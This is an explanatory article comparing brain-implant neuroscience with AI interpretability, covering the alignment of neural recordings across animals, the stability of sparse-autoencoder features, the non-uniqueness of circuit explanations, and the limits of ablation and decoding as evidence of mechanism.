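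Suppose that two summary signals describe a monkey's reaches, and that by Friday a different set of neurons has turned the pattern by a quarter circle:

| Reach | Monday | Friday | Friday after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Up | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Left | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Down | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Monday's decoder would decode Friday's rightward reach as upward. CCA finds the quarter turn, with both correlations equal to 1, and the old decoder works again once the turn is corrected. But the researchers had to know which reaches to pair. If they had paired Friday's upward reaches with Monday's rightward ones, and so on around the circle, the correlations would still have been perfect, but every decoded movement would have been wrong.

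### Similar activity in different brains

In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues used this kind of alignment on monkey recordings that spanned up to two years. The electrodes picked up different neurons over time, but the aligned activity stayed similar enough for reliable decoding. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023), Safaie, Chang and colleagues tested whether alignment also works between animals. Three monkeys reached from a central point to one of eight targets. The researchers reduced each session to ten summary signals and aligned 126 pairs of sessions, each pair from two different monkeys.

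CCA maximises correlation, so it will find some similarity even between unrelated signals. Safaie and colleagues therefore aligned randomly chosen stretches of behaviour as well, which gave much lower correlations. Correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two halves of one monkey's session. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted another's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on that second monkey. The result held for less regular reaches and while the monkeys were only planning to move. Correlations were lower in four mice pulling a joystick, perhaps because their movements varied more.

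The researchers tested whether the same movement has to produce the same activity. They trained pairs of artificial networks to produce nearly identical movements while penalising similarity in their internal activity. The pairs aligned poorly, so similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar activity. The test is somewhat artificial because the penalty forced the networks apart, so it shows that different solutions exist but not that two brains would be likely to find them.

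Engineers have begun to use this similarity between people. In *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026) pooled surface recordings from several patients who spoke during brain surgery. According to the Cogan Lab, which published the code, they aligned the patients' brain activity with a method based on CCA, and decoders trained on the pooled data did better than those trained on one patient. Greg Cogan, who co-led the work, says in Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* that combining as little as five minutes of a new patient's recordings with the other patients' data was enough for a working decoder.

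*Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* reports a similar result for electrodes inside the cortex. Its phoneme decoder was trained on recordings from both T12 and T15, and it did at least as well as decoders trained on only one person's recordings. A separate adjustment for each person and day replaced the activity x with Mx + c before it reached the shared part of the decoder.

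All of these methods need a new translation for each new brain. A neuron in one monkey has no identifiable counterpart in another, but the relations between activity patterns recur, such as which reaches have similar patterns and which have opposite ones. Pooling is therefore good evidence that the brain's code repeats at the population level, but it gives little evidence about smaller parts.

### Training the same SAE twice

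An SAE starts from random numbers, which are determined by a "seed". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both were trained on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is a strict limit in the layer's 768 dimensions because random directions there are nearly always close to perpendicular.

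Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. When the researchers compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Being easy to interpret therefore doesn't show that a feature would turn up in another training run.

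Later results are more favourable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a match in the other SAEs.

| Model | Features per SAE | Average share with a match in another SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

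The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the SAEs read from different parts of the models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the writing directions. SAE size probably explains some of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between larger SAEs trained on the same model.

Individual features also varied widely around the average of 75 per cent. About 52 per cent of the GPT-2 features turned up in nearly every SAE, and about 10 per cent in almost none. These unstable features were active less often and were more likely to respond to fragments of words. Removing them from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

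As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, although some still received convincing labels. The stable features in the real GPT-2 therefore seem to depend on something the model learned. Researchers can select for recurring features by training several SAEs and keeping the features that appear repeatedly. Gerasimov and colleagues combined such features into one SAE, which after brief further training reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

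### No natural size for the dictionary

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and that choice affects what the features mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

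Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they captured information it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already had, often in a more specific form.

Larger SAEs also combine features because the sparsity penalty encourages it. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn those six features, while a larger one may learn nine, one for each combination.

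To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions that one of the large SAEs had learned. The second SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When another language model was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so this method probably missed some of what makes up many features.

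An SAE can also divide up a curved concept in more than one way. Suppose it has to reconstruct points on a circle, such as the days of the week, with one active direction at a time. It needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error within 10 per cent of the radius, and 315 for 1 per cent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that if too few directions can be active together, the number needed grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. The 32 directions can start at any angle, so two training runs can easily divide the circle differently, as Bhalla and colleagues suggested.

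If this explains much of the disagreement between SAEs, methods that look for whole shapes should give more consistent results. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested one that switches groups of directions on and off together. Grouping directions helps but doesn't remove the dependence on the seed. Over ten seeds, the method recovered line segments, spheres, helices and doughnut shapes almost every time, but other shapes appeared in only some runs.

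### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuit explanations are not unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

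The researchers deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit in 536 different ways as a series of logical steps. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like the steps of each. For both algorithms, they found units that, when changed, altered the output exactly as expected from the algorithm. They found 159 such matches in total.

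Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpretations across all circuits rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Some of these probably differ only in small details, such as an extra connection that doesn't affect the output. But networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the problem could be smaller for them, but nobody can check every circuit in a model of that size.

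In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite studies of language models in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though different components carried it out.

### A stable subspace with unstable axes?

Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the directions of unstable features differed between SAEs but tended to lie in the same part of the activation space. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they learned for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

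The evidence from GPT-2 itself is less clear. The unstable features share a region that effectively fills about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the variation in unrelated directions. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE, which worked about equally well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability arises this way.

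It is tempting to conclude that brains and AI models both have stable subspaces without fixed axes. But part of the resemblance comes from the methods. Suppose a decoder reads a variable as w·x, and R is any rotation. If one rotates both the activity and the weights, the reading does not change:

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

Every rotation of a subspace therefore supports an equally good linear decoder, so decoding accuracy can't show which axes a system uses, or whether it uses particular axes at all. CCA's correlations are unaffected by stretching as well as rotation. Safaie and colleagues would have found the same correlations whether or not their monkeys' brains had matching axes, so their study is evidence for a shared subspace but didn't test whether the axes match.

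Two SAEs trained with different seeds describe the same activations of the same model, so any disagreement between them has to come from the SAEs' training and can't be a counterpart of representational drift. Two language models trained separately would be a closer match for two monkeys, which have different brains.

### When sparsity picks out the axes

SAEs can in principle identify the right axes, which CCA can't, because the sparsity penalty changes when the axes rotate. Suppose a layer has two features with perpendicular directions, and only one is ever active at a time. With the right axes, a feature at strength 1 has the coordinates (1, 0) and a penalty of 1. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates are about 0.71 in size and the penalty is 1.41. Training should therefore find the right axes, since their penalty is lower. But if both features are always active and their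 strengths follow the same bell curve around zero, the data form a round cloud. Every rotation then has the same average penalty, so the penalty can't be used to find the right axes.

The features must also be sparse enough for the size of the layer. Klindt and colleagues state that N features can be recovered from a layer with M units if M is greater than a constant times K log(N/K), where K is the maximum number of features active at once. For 40 active features out of 4,096, K log(N/K) is about 185 before multiplying by the constant, well below the 768 units of a layer in Pythia 160M. But this guarantee assumes that the directions are already known, and an SAE has to learn them.

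Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, work out when two training runs should agree on both the directions and the active features. The reconstruction has to be accurate and the data varied enough. Features that are active together need sufficiently distinct directions, and no two features may always occur together. They also prove that two runs can agree on the directions and still disagree on which features are active. For example, with the three directions at 120 degrees, if strengths can be negative, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same activations as feature 3 at strength −1.

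The researchers then modified a TopK SAE to allow negative strengths, penalise overlap between features that might be active together, and use an encoder that refines its output in five steps instead of a single-step one. The table compares pairs of SAEs with different seeds. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Data and SAE | Agreement on directions | Agreement on active features |
|---|---|---|
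| Artificial, standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Artificial, all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 160M, standard TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia 160M, negative strengths only | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 160M, all three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the improved SAE found nearly the same features every time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the artificial features could have negative strengths, which a standard TopK SAE can't represent with a single feature. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths helped, but making all three changes left agreement slightly below the standard SAE's. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't meet the conditions, for example because some concepts lie on circles and have no preferred axes. Their experiment can't distinguish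 between these explanations.

A method can also find the same features every time without finding the right ones. PCA gives essentially the same axes on every run over the same data, but it picks the axes along which the activations vary most, and the model may not use those for anything. Similarly, basic ReLU SAEs were by far the most repeatable kind in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, with only 0.3 per cent of features unstable, but at similar sparsity they explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK SAEs.

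## Does reading a signal show that the system uses it?

A feature that appears in every training run, or a variable that a probe reads accurately, may still have no effect on what the system does. The test is to change the feature or variable and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The weights of an accurate decoder can also be misleading about where a signal is.

### Weight on a channel without the signal

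Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest plus a stronger disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. With made-up numbers for four moments, the recordings might look like this:

| Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
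|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The best linear decoder has weights (1, −1) and recovers the signal exactly. Channel 2's weight is equal in magnitude to channel 1's, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. Anyone who used the weights to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that it was in both channels.

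The better map is the pattern, which is the change the signal causes in each channel. Channel 1 averages 2 when the signal is present and 1 when it is absent, while Channel 2 averages 1 in both cases, so the pattern is (1, 0).

A decoder's weights have to both amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and a single weight doesn't show which it is doing. A positive weight can also cancel noise. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, channel 1 correlates with the correct answer at 0.83 and channel 2 at only 0.04. Yet the best decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, with the same sign, and its output correlates with the correct answer at 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on decoder weights could cut in the wrong place.

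For a single linear decoder, one can calculate the pattern from the weights:

a = Σw / σ²

Here Σ is the table of covariances between channels, w is the list of weights, and σ² is the variance of the decoder's output. The formula gives each channel's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the example, the covariance is 0.25 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, and the output's variance is 0.25, which gives (1, 0) again. The weights and the pattern are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they rarely are in brain recordings. Researchers still use the conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, but it can't correct a decoder that has extracted the wrong signal.

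The speech decoder with weights (1, −0.75) also gave weight to an electrode that carried no speech signal. It used this second electrode only to cancel the gesture signal in the first.

The distinction also affects steering. Using the decoder's weights as a steering direction, by adding (1, −1) to the two channels, is equivalent to raising the signal by 2 and lowering the heartbeat by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) would change only the signal. An SAE learns separate directions for reading and writing, but a linear probe supplies only weights for reading, so steering with them may change other variables as well.

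### Readable but unused

Even the correct pattern shows only where a signal appears. In the motor cortex, some readable signals don't reach the muscles. When a monkey knows where it will have to reach but must wait for a cue, many neurons in its motor and premotor cortex already fire according to the planned direction, yet its arm stays still. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (Kalaska, 2019) describes one explanation, that the changes in different neurons' firing cancel out before they reach the muscles.

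In a simple example, two neurons drive a muscle with the sum of their changes in firing rate. During planning they change by +5 and −5, so the muscle receives 0. During movement they change by +5 and +5, so it receives 10. A decoder that subtracts the second neuron's change from the first's gets 10 during planning, so it can detect the plan even though the muscle receives no input.

The plan still matters later. Kalaska reports that the state of the planning activity when the cue appeared was related to how quickly the monkey then moved. Whether a system uses a variable can therefore depend on which later stage we examine, and when.

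Other readable signals may have no such later role. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, which found that an object's category could be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Similarly, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. The same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed that a probe's accuracy for a property doesn't necessarily reflect how much a language model's behaviour depends on it.

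Collecting more data from ordinary inputs doesn't always show whether a model uses a signal. Suppose two units always have the same value and the output is always twice that value. The model could be computing 2x₁, 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂. Raising only the first unit by 1 would raise the output by 2, 0 or 1, but no ordinary input can show which formula the model uses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an edit moves activations in a direction in which they never vary on their own, the observed data are compatible with any effect, without further assumptions about the model.

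They also measured the problem in four combinations of language model and SAE. In one example, which they picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method ranked SAE features by their association with the model's answers. Zeroing the top feature barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature was a much smaller edit, but it raised the probability to 0.403.

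Guo and colleagues then tested whether one can predict the direction of such effects. A probe's predictions had the right sign in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from the model's gradient, which gives the output's response to a tiny change in each activation, had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent. The probe's result looks worse than guessing, probably in part because it read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier.

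The gradient's success is partly to be expected, because it is calculated from the model's response to a small edit. It is useful mainly because one calculation per prompt covers every feature. The features it selected also had larger effects on prompts the researchers had not used to select them. It is less reliable for large edits, because the model's response can change as the edit gets larger.

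### A cursor that only the recorded neurons can move

Nobody can calculate such a gradient for a brain. During an ordinary reach, far more neurons contribute than anyone can record, so a neuron whose firing follows the hand may or may not help to move it. A brain-computer interface removes this uncertainty for the cursor it controls, because only the recorded neurons can move the cursor. The experimenters also choose the map from firing rates to movement, so they can require a particular pattern of activity and test whether the animal can produce it.

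Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with two monkeys that moved a cursor to one of eight targets. Each day the researchers used 85 to 91 channels from the motor cortex. Some neurons tended to become more active together, while others tended to change in opposite directions. The researchers summarised these shared changes with ten numbers, called factors. The intrinsic manifold is the set of activity patterns that the ten factors can describe, here a flat subspace.

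Their decoder worked in two stages, first converting firing rates to factors and then factors to cursor velocity. Without its scaling and smoothing, it is

v = K B u

where u is the list of firing rates, B converts it to the ten factors and K converts those to velocity. The researchers could shuffle the inputs to either stage. Shuffling the factors, v = K P B u, changes what each familiar pattern does to the cursor. Shuffling the neurons, v = K B P u, means that the monkey may need patterns it doesn't normally produce.

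An example with three neurons shows the difference between a signal that can be read and one that the system uses. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate, neuron 3 varies separately, and the cursor's speed is originally neuron 1's rate minus neuron 3's.

| Firing rates of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Original map (1 − 3) | Familiar patterns swapped (3 − 1) | Neurons 2 and 3 swapped (1 − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
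| 10, 10, 4 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 10 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10, 4, 4 (never occurs naturally) | 6 | −6 | 6 |

After the first swap, the monkey can reverse the cursor's direction by producing the second pattern where it used to produce the first. After the second swap, no familiar pattern moves the cursor, so the monkey would have to make neurons 1 and 2 fire at different rates. The real maps were less extreme because the researchers chose ones the monkeys could still use a little from the start.

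Each monkey practised with the normal map, switched to an altered one for 400 or 600 trials, and then returned to the normal one. The researchers scored learning as the share of lost performance that the monkey recovered. Both monkeys recovered significantly more when the altered map stayed within the intrinsic manifold (42 sessions) than when it did not (54 sessions). They usually regained good control with maps within the manifold, but their control stayed poor with maps outside it.

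Their behaviour after the return to the normal map supports this. After practising a map within the manifold, they briefly did worse with the normal one, as people do when they take off distorting glasses they have got used to. After practising a map outside the manifold, they showed no such effect, which suggests they had learned little.

Sadtler and colleagues also checked several other explanations. The two kinds of map reduced performance equally at first, were equally far from the normal map, and required similar changes in the neurons' preferred directions. The monkeys hardly moved their hands with either. For one monkey, the maps outside the manifold involved a larger space of possible solutions, which could have made them harder to learn. The researchers removed that difference for the second monkey and got the same result.

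The experiment is good evidence that the ten-dimensional subspace is a property of the brain and not just a convenient summary of the data. It is weaker evidence that the ten factors themselves are properties of the brain, since other axes would describe the same subspace equally well.

It also doesn't show why learning failed. In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) trained artificial recurrent networks on a version of the task. When every unit received a correct error signal, the networks learned both kinds of map equally well. When the error signal was moderately noisy or reached only some units, they learned maps inside the manifold better. When the networks had to work out the error signal by comparing their own activity with the cursor's movement, they succeeded only with maps inside the manifold.

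The three-neuron example suggests why maps outside the manifold are harder to learn. If no familiar pattern moves the cursor, the monkey gets no clue about which neuron to change. The brain may therefore be able to produce the new patterns but have trouble finding them. Monkeys can learn these maps if researchers introduce them gradually over several days. This fits the explanation, but the slower learning could also reflect changes in the network's connections.

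### Sequences that monkeys could not reverse

Neural activity also changes in a characteristic order. A network's connections should make some sequences of activity easy to produce and others difficult. Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues tested this prediction in monkeys in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025).

According to fmread's *Dynamical Constraints on Neural Population Activity*, a summary of the study, the researchers recorded neural activity on about 90 channels and reduced it to ten numbers, which set the cursor's position. They could display the same activity from different angles, like the shadow of an object lit from different sides. One view made the cursor easy to control. Another showed the natural sequences of activity most clearly, and the researchers used that view when they asked the monkeys to run a sequence backwards.

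The monkeys could see the cursor and earned a reward for success, but they could not make it follow the required path. The cursor first followed its natural path, then hooked back towards the target. When the researchers required it to stay within a gradually narrowing corridor around the required path, it still followed its natural path, even when that meant the monkeys failed.

This experiment tests whether monkeys can change their sequences of neural activity at will. Aaron Batista, one of the lead researchers, calls it a "direct causal test" in the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). It is weaker evidence that movement depends on those sequences. Most people can't bend their ring finger fully without moving the fingers beside it, but typing doesn't depend on that link. To show that the brain uses a sequence, researchers would have to disrupt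 the sequence and see whether the movement is impaired.

In Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, Byron Yu, who led the work with Batista, describes the sequences as obligatory over one to two hours. In the commentary *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) likewise concludes that they cannot change rapidly. Neither claim rules out change over weeks of practice.

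### When removing a part misleads

Researchers can test whether a system uses one of its parts by disrupting that part, but the result can depend on how they disrupt it. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one of the regions involved in song, the bird's singing deteriorates at once, which suggests that the region is necessary. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing deteriorates at first but later recovers, which suggests that it is not.

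Hu and colleagues' explanation is that suddenly silencing a region also disturbs the downstream regions that normally receive its input. A deficit after silencing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the silenced region performs the impaired function. After a permanent lesion, the downstream regions have time to settle. But recovery alone doesn't prove that the lesioned region was unimportant, since other regions can sometimes take over a lost function.

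In language models, removing a component can instead understate its contribution. Hu and colleagues cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024), who removed attention heads and found that later components partly compensated. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 when the first is missing, the total falls only from 4 to 3. The measured effect is then 1, a third of what the first head normally contributes. The amount of compensation varied between inputs, so researchers can't correct the result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

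Redundancy can hide a part's contribution even when the other parts don't change to compensate. Cochlear implant users understood speech as well as before with five of their 15 electrodes switched off, even though those electrodes had carried usable sound.

The replacement value matters too. If a unit's activation normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 moves it far outside that range. Setting it to its average of 5 removes the variation but keeps it within the range. The two edits can have very different effects, and only the second shows what the unit's usual variation contributes.

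Something similar seems to happen with single neurons. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, discuss an experiment that used light to make individual neurons fire in living animals. Using the activity of the surrounding cells, a decoder could much more easily identify which neuron had fired when the pulse was artificial than when it was natural. An artificial pulse therefore leaves a more distinctive trace than the same neuron's normal activity. Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest distinguishing interventions that fit the network's usual activity from those that push the network away from it.

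Combining interventions can sometimes rule out explanations that a single intervention leaves open. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Activity in the frontal motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Evidently, each side could hold the plan and help restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they might have concluded that the region hardly mattered.

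### Changing features to test a circuit

Researchers use similar tests to check their explanations of language models. In circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in 2025, researchers train a stand-in for parts of a model, built from sparse features, and trace which features raise or lower others on one prompt. They then change the same features in the original model to see whether it behaves as the traced circuit predicts.

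In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit led from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. We would not expect this from a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, so the test is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the researchers said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

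A test on one prompt also doesn't show what a feature does elsewhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts. They used three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Gemma 2 2B and recorded how each removal changed the model's scores for possible next words. They compared reconstructions of the activations with and without the feature, to avoid counting the SAE's errors as effects of the feature.

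Few features had a consistent effect in a single direction. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to a fact, such as the country a city is in, from those tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a fact feature more often changed the output in a structured way, though usually along several directions. Removing an operation feature mostly had scattered effects.

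The model may still use these features despite the scatter. A feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "river" more likely in another, even though its function is the same in both. A test for one fixed change in the output would miss this, and steering with such a feature would have no single predictable result.

The comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair, however, because the researchers selected the fact features by whether swapping them changed the model's answer, and the operation features by when they were active. Some of the operation features may therefore have had little effect, which could also make their effects look scattered.

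### From a reading to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose a series of questions for moving from an observation to a claim about how a system works. The examples in the right-hand column show why each question matters.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the method of measurement? | Setting a unit to zero or to its average can give different effects |
| Is this the right kind of part to study? | A variable with no neuron of its own may be readable from the population |
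| Does later processing use the information? | A monkey's plan is readable before it reaches the muscles |
| What does the part do? | A copying feature has a steady job but a varying effect on the output |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | Each half of the mouse's motor cortex can restore the other |
| What stays the same in other conditions or models? | Two SAEs may share a subspace but not its directions |

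The question about measurement applies at every stage. Researchers don't have to address the others in this order, and a single study may answer only one or two. After seeing the answers, they may also need to revisit an earlier question, such as whether they chose the right kind of part to study.

Showing that a part matters does not show what it does. Suppose removing a feature makes a model worse at arithmetic. The feature might carry one of the numbers, or it might indicate that the prompt contains a sum. To tell these apart, a researcher could swap in the feature's activation from a prompt with a different number. The answer should change to match the new number if the feature carries the number, and stay the same if it only indicates a sum.

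Hu and colleagues based their proposal on past cases in neuroscience and AI, and they have not tested whether researchers who follow it reach better conclusions. They also don't specify how many successful predictions are enough. Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched small XOR networks and found that two different algorithms both passed tests of this kind. More than one explanation can therefore pass the intervention tests that researchers happen to choose.

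## How far do lessons from implants carry over to AI models?

A motor implant records from a few hundred sites in a brain of 86 billion neurons, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can record every number in it. Some of the difficulties with implants come from this limited access and don't apply to models, but others have little to do with access. In some respects, the brain is easier to study than a model.

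### What brains and models each make easier

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who works on artificial networks, lists complete recording first among interpretability's advantages over neuroscience. Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like. They can also run the same prompt twice, change a single number in the model the second time, and then restore the original.

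Location is a better guide to function in the brain than in a typical layer of an AI model. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a brain saves both by keeping cells that exchange many signals close together. This probably helps to explain the orderly maps in the motor and visual cortex, which allow a surgeon to aim for the hand area. In a typical model layer, the distance between units makes no difference. Swapping unit 5 with unit 500, along with all their connections, would leave the output unchanged, so a unit's position in its layer gives a researcher no clue to its function.

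Implant users get better at using a crude signal, but a model with fixed weights doesn't, so implants may make steering look more promising than it is. Repeating an experiment on a model that isn't learning does give the same result, though, which may not be true of a brain recovering from damage.

Implant engineers also know which variable they want to decode, so their successes are a better guide to probes than to SAEs, which researchers use to find unknown features.

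### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a system given complete access to it. They applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so a simulation could give the state of all 3,510 transistors, or switches, at any moment. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

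"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were each necessary for all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, although the usual logic of such experiments would label some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". If only Donkey Kong happened to subtract a number while starting up, damage to the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong.

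The other methods also produced results that looked like discoveries:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relations | The five transistors shown as examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
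| Average the activity in each region | Different rhythms in different regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results | True, but in Pitfall the method missed the effect in the other direction |
| Reduce all activity to six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

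An engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that adds or subtracts them. None of Jonas and Kording's analyses led to that description. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes between finding what a system represents and finding what operations it performs on those representations. Jonas and Kording's methods partly succeeded at the first and failed at the second. A list of SAE features has the same limitation because it doesn't include the steps that connect the features.

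Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* recounts that when Jonas presented the study, some neuroscientists said they had had the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and that they rewire themselves as they learn. A chip also runs many programs on the same hardware, whereas a brain has no software separate from its hardware.

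That last objection also affects the comparison with AI models. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a model's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. If so, editing a model is more like editing the code of Donkey Kong than breaking the chip's transistors, so a model could have parts devoted to one task even though the chip has none.

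Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that Jonas and Kording left out stimulation. Someone who could set a transistor's inputs and watch its output would soon learn how it works, and could then move on to small groups of transistors and eventually a whole adder. But this works because engineers built the chip from modules within modules, and Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain is built that way.

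Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their experiments if the chip had performed one computation at a time, or if they had known to look for an adder. AI researchers can often get closer to isolating a single computation by comparing prompts that differ in one word.

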